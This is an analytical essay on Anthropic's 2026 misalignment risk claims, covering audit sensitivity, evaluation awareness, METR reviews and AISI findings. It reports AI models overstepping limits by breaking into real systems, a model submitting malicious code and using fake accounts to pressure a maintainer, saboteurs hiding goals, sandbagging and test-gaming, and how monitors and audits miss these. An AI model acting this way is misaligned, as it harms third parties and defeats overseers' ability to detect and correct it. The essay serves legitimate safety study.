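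Anthropic divides unintended misalignment into three kinds. Known misalignment is what the company has already observed. Unknown pervasive misalignment would affect behaviour in a wide range of situations, and unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in some. In principle, the risk from each kind is the product of the probability that it exists, the harm it would do if nobody stopped it, and the probability that nobody stops it.

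| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Harm if nobody stops it | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | No limit claimed | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Not bounded separately | Low on average, allowing for the chance that it does not exist (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

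Claim 3 is that the models lack pervasive misalignment. Anthropic sets no limit on the harm such misalignment could do, and considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. Reassurance about this kind of misalignment therefore depends almost entirely on its absence.

Claims 7 and 8 cover risks that the table leaves out. Claim 7 is that the eight routes are enough to consider, and the main argument for it is that Anthropic tried hard to think of others. Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, because it would be difficult to insert unnoticed and few people would have a motive.

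### How Claim 1 makes a null result count

Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which Anthropic defines as the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight it uses to evaluate models and limit the harm they do. A model with this ability could plan and carry out a misaligned action without leaving evidence that Anthropic would notice.

Claim 1 is not in the table because it does not describe a kind of misalignment. It affects the sensitivity of every search that the other claims rely on, so a clean assessment is much weaker evidence if Claim 1 is doubtful. For example, an assessment might catch 95% of severely misaligned models that cannot hide their misalignment, and none that can. If one severely misaligned model in 20 can hide it, the assessment has a sensitivity of about 90%, and finding nothing lowers a 10% prior probability of severe misalignment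 to about 1.1%. If half of them can hide it, the sensitivity is 47.5%, and finding nothing lowers the probability only to about 5.5%.

Claim 1 is also an absence claim, but about an ability instead of a goal. That makes it easier to test, because a developer can ask a model to evade a monitor and see how well it does. But the test measures the ability only if the model is trying. A model that is good at hiding things might also hide that skill, as Cedar and Oak hid their abilities in the sandbagging game. Training on correct solutions brought out those abilities. A developer could try something similar here, but it would have to know what successful evasion looks like.

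Anthropic acknowledges this weakness. The first limitation it lists is that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and the second is that relevant abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow.

### Four reasons to expect no pervasive misalignment

Anthropic gives four supports for Claim 3 and says how far each one goes by itself:

| Support | How likely it makes unknown severe pervasive misalignment |
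|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training designed to produce misalignment | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training that these models actually received | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment | Unlikely |

Anthropic's argument from earlier models is that it trained them in similar ways and has seen no severe pervasive misalignment in any of them. Claim 1 is most plausible for older, weaker models, so the absence of observed misalignment is fairly good evidence about them. It is weaker evidence about Mythos 5 and Model 2, because an aim or habit could appear for the first time in a more capable model.

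Anthropic's second supporting argument draws on experiments in which it deliberately trained models to be misaligned. The resulting misalignment was pervasive but not subtle, so the company expects it would have noticed anything similar in a real model. It also doubts that ordinary training would produce misalignment on this scale. This is the least convincing of the four supporting arguments. Researchers may have produced only obvious misalignment because subtle misalignment is rare, or because they have not found the conditions that produce it. Anthropic became less confident in this argument after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an episode that nobody had designed as an experiment in misalignment.

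Anthropic's third argument is that a model is unlikely to behave badly after release if that kind of behaviour never appeared during training. The company can check for such behaviour in an enormous number of training transcripts. But the situations in training may differ from those in use. Training can also change what a model's output reveals about its reasons, as Golechha and colleagues found when their models learned to cheat while describing an honest attempt.

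The argument also depends on how well Anthropic knows its own training process. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews the disclosed mistakes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had expected errors at least as bad. He was moderately reassured, assuming Anthropic had not silently left out the worst ones. Outside readers have to make the same assumption, because they cannot weigh training evidence that Anthropic does not publish.

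The last support is Anthropic's alignment assessment of each model. The company argues that it gives misalignment many chances to appear, that it still works on models that suspect they are being tested, and that training is unlikely to have taught the models merely to pass it. The researcher Ajeya Cotra is less sure about the last point, writing in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught their models to game alignment benchmarks.

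Anthropic rates pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely", a stronger conclusion than any of the four supports justifies alone. Combining them is reasonable to the extent that they would fail for different reasons. But the first and last both treat a lack of observed misbehaviour as evidence, so a family of models with strong covert capabilities would defeat both. The argument from training has the same weakness if a model can behave well whenever someone might read the transcript. Only the second is partly independent, because it also concerns how easily misalignment arises, and Anthropic has become less confident in it. The four supports together are better evidence than any one of them, but they could all miss the kind of case that Claim 1 is meant to exclude.

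### Misalignment that appears only in some contexts

Anthropic's Claim 4 is that the expected harm from severe context-dependent misalignment is low. This could be true even if a model had some such misalignment, and Anthropic does not argue that it is absent. The support for Claim 4 parallels that for Claim 3 but is weaker, because behaviour that appears only in unusual situations leaves fewer traces in training, in the records of earlier models and in the assessment.

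Anthropic also argues that current models are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe by any of the eight routes, because each would require a model to get many things right in succession. This argument applies whatever the model's aims are, so it does not depend on detecting misalignment, but Anthropic has to make it again for each more capable model. Anthropic concedes that some forms of context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

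In its August report, Anthropic raised the overall rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Most press coverage led with this change, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The new rating means that Anthropic was no longer willing to make the stronger claim. It doesn't mean that the company had found a dangerous goal, since it thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". The size of the change is hard to judge because the ratings are words rather than numbers, and because the subject being rated also changed, from "sabotage" in February to "misalignment in high-stakes settings" in August.

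### What the saboteur audit tested

Anthropic's pilot report had cited its pre-release audits as evidence that current models were unlikely to sabotage the company. Treutlein and colleagues tested whether those audits would detect a model that did. The auditor caught all three sabotaging models and cleared both benign ones. This result is the most direct evidence for the fourth support of Claim 3.

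Anthropic made the saboteurs from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew about the company's internal systems. It instructed this model to sabotage Anthropic's work and let it plan in a private scratchpad, then deleted the instructions and the scratchpad and trained models to imitate the remaining actions. The tasks came from real internal use of Claude, so the auditing agent had to invent scenarios that resembled real work closely enough to trigger the sabotage. The agent succeeded even with models that committed clear sabotage in fewer than 1% of tasks in a separate test on ordinary users' coding sessions.

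In one audit transcript, a saboteur refused an employee's request to release another model without authorisation. But in its reasoning, the saboteur described a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and considered that refusing might build trust if the request was a test. An auditor who could see only the refusal would have counted the transcript as evidence of good alignment.

Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide such thoughts. They list three harder cases for future work: sabotage so subtle that no single action looks suspicious, models trained to hide their misalignment, and models that notice an audit and behave well until it ends. A model in any of these cases would have some of the covert capabilities that are unlikely according to Claim 1. The experiment therefore helps show that an audit works if Claim 1 is true, but it provides no evidence for Claim 1.

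The audit's sensitivity is also uncertain, because three detections out of three give a 95% confidence interval from 29% to 100%, and none of the saboteurs was as capable as Mythos 5.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed four leading models in the role of coding assistants inside an AI company and found no confirmed instances of them sabotaging safety research. This result is useful because a team outside Anthropic ran the tests. But the UK's AI Security Institute built its method on Petri, the Anthropic program that the saboteur audit also used, so the two results are not fully independent. A model that recognised Petri's scenarios as tests could have passed both.

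### When the model suspects a test

The third limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognise when they are being evaluated (evaluation awareness) more often than the company believes. Auditors can count only the cases where a model writes in its reasoning that a situation looks like a test, so they would miss any where it recognises a test without writing this down.

Interpretability's clearest contribution has been to detect when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't write so in its scratchpad. According to Transformer, tools that examine the model's internals indicated that this happened in about 29% of the transcripts from Mythos Preview's behavioural testing. Good behaviour in those transcripts is weak evidence of how the model behaves when it thinks the stakes are real. The true share could be higher, because the tools may have missed some cases.

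In 2025, Anthropic suppressed internal features linked to suspicion of a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reran its tests. Some of these changes increased misbehaviour. If suppressing such features doesn't change a model's behaviour, an auditor has some reason to think that its good behaviour didn't depend on suspecting a test. But this inference holds only if the researchers have found all the relevant features.

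Interpretability has not provided the kind of evidence that enumerative safety was meant to produce. Anthropic's researchers instead use interpretability tools to look for particular things, such as a model's suspicion that it is being tested or a mismatch between its words and its internal state. A search that finds something can correct a mistaken impression from the model's behaviour, but the value of finding nothing again depends on how sensitive the search is, which nobody has measured on models like these.

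### How much METR could check

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports several times, with very different access:

| Review | Subject | What METR could use |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The pilot report | Drafts with and without redactions, and other material |
| March 2026 | The Opus 4.6 report | The report without redactions, and other material |
| October 2026 | The misalignment section of the August report | Anthropic's internal version of the report only |
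| November 2026 | The section on automated research in the August report | A private version of the report and extensive non-public data |

For the pilot, Anthropic also asked METR to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. The second review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly but that more analysis would have improved the report in places.

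METR's October 2026 review covers Claims 1 to 8. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe it as relatively lightweight. They had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced broader access for independent evaluators, and they expect different terms in future. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part but did neither. METR made small changes after the company's feedback but kept all of its conclusions. A week later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summed up METR's response as questioning the risk report's methodology.

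Reviewers who see only a report can check whether its conclusions follow from the evidence in it, such as whether four supports that share an assumption justify the step from "unlikely" to "very unlikely". They cannot read the transcripts behind the assessment, run their own tests on Model 2, or find evidence that Anthropic overlooked. METR's October review therefore checks the argument but does not test Anthropic's estimates of how sensitive its searches were.

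METR had more latitude in November. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended on the redacted material. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. The review does not test Claim 3, but it is an example of a reviewer with good access accepting a company's overall conclusion while doubting one step in the argument for it.

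### Seven months without anyone noticing

Soon after the period the August report covers, Anthropic learned that its models had already broken into real systems. It began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July 2026. The office of US Representative Casar pointed out in a letter to the company that this was two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. The office found nothing to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

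Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The AI agent it used to collect the transcripts had missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident that had gone unnoticed since January.

The first search failed because it left out relevant transcripts. Greater sensitivity could not have fixed this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

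Finding the known incidents again is a check on the search's sensitivity, much like finding planted faults in a program. By itself, finding four out of four gives a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 100% for the detection rate. The check is also somewhat lenient, because Anthropic knew about the four incidents when it designed the search, and others might look different. The first scan could miss an incident that did not involve the internet. The search is good evidence that those transcripts contained few other break-ins of this type, but it provides almost none about other types of misbehaviour.

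Anthropic found no attempt in these incidents to coordinate with other copies of Claude, evade oversight or pursue any goal beyond the assigned exercise. That fits with Claim 3, since a model with severe pervasive misalignment might be expected to do some of these things. The company also said that the incidents were more serious cases of faults it had already described. This is a problem for Claim 2, because it means Anthropic had underestimated how much harm known misalignment could do.

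They also show a gap between Claim 1 and the conclusion Anthropic draws from it. The models made no effort to hide what they were doing, yet nobody noticed for months. Even if a model cannot conceal what it does, a search that finds nothing is informative only if someone examined the right evidence.

### Reasons that persuaded the investigators

When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents, it described them as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. It based this judgement on the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly referred to the internet as a simulation. In September it withdrew the judgement, saying it should have avoided strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

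The company changed its mind after it altered the evidence in the original transcripts and re-ran the models from points within them. When it gave Mythos 5 clearer signs that the internet was real, the model more readily acknowledged that it might do harm, but it usually attacked anyway, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw single results from the incident, without the preceding conversation, were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

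Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interprets evidence to justify carrying on. The other two models it studied in depth had different faults. An internal research model wrongly concluded that it was using a copy of the entire internet. It stopped the attack when it identified its mistake, but in most re-runs from earlier points it continued. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company and assumed that it had permission. When researchers added clues that it lacked permission, it attacked much less often.

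Interpretability played a small part in this investigation. It weakly suggested that some of Mythos 5's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state, and that the internal research model had rationalised the evidence in order to continue. Most of the evidence for biased reasoning came from the re-runs, which use only the model's inputs and outputs.

Claim 1 concerns models that intentionally undermine oversight. Mythos 5 may not have intended to do this, but its reasoning misled Anthropic's first investigation. When Anthropic later tested an automated monitor on the transcript, the same reasoning led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was taking place. A model that deceives itself, or behaves as if it does, can make a null result unreliable without having the covert capabilities that Claim 1 describes.

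In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. They did so only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what these rates imply for real systems. It thinks changes to training explain at least some of the improvement, and it found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a held-out test.

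### What the UK institute found

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic had not yet reviewed these transcripts when it published the August report.

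In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise as a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated people, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model writes that it believes it is in a simulation.

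Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behave better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the dispute is over whether better training improved the models or the models recognised that they were being evaluated. Both explanations predict the same test results, but they differ on what the models would do on a real network, and a claim that the models lack hidden misalignment has to cover that behaviour.

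In December, AISI published evidence that bears on Claim 1 more generally. The institute has tracked properties that let people or other AI systems catch a model misbehaving, such as whether the model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from pre-release tests that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated in May. UK AISI's accompanying summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), stresses that oversight matters more because developers cannot yet guarantee that their models will behave as intended.

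If this trend continues, Anthropic could run the same assessment on each new model, find nothing, and have less reason for confidence each time. The company would need to measure covert capabilities again for every model and lower its confidence in Claim 3 as those capabilities grow.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind claim

Google DeepMind has relied on an argument similar to Claim 1. In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at the company built five tests of whether a model can work out how to evade oversight, and eleven tests of how well it reasons about itself and its situation. They argued that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm through scheming (covertly pursuing an aim its developer does not share). None of the leading models they tested showed a worrying level of either ability.

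This argument would hold even for a model with a hidden goal, so it doesn't require searching for one. It depends on the tests bringing out the model's full ability, and it no longer applies once a model passes them. The 2025 results cannot support the claim for the much more capable models of late 2026.

In the same year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which specialises in testing for scheming, reported results from training OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as lying or secretly withholding information. The share of test runs with a covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%. Some covert behaviour remained, so the researchers did not claim it was absent, and they warned that part of the fall might come from evaluation awareness. When they manipulated the model's reasoning, it acted covertly less often if it thought it was being tested.

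The three companies' claims are hard to compare because they concern different things. Anthropic argues that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to exist, Google DeepMind argued that its models could not act on it effectively, and OpenAI reported how often one model took certain actions. An outside assessor can ask the same questions about several companies, as METR did in a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk that AI agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, in which they would run without the company's permission.

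Cotra thinks that comparing safety claims first requires structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and a settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. In her view, neither exists yet. Anthropic's numbered claims are a step towards the first. For the second, an outsider would need to know how often Anthropic's assessment detects severe misalignment in models that are trying to hide it, and no published experiment gives that rate for Mythos 5 or Model 2.
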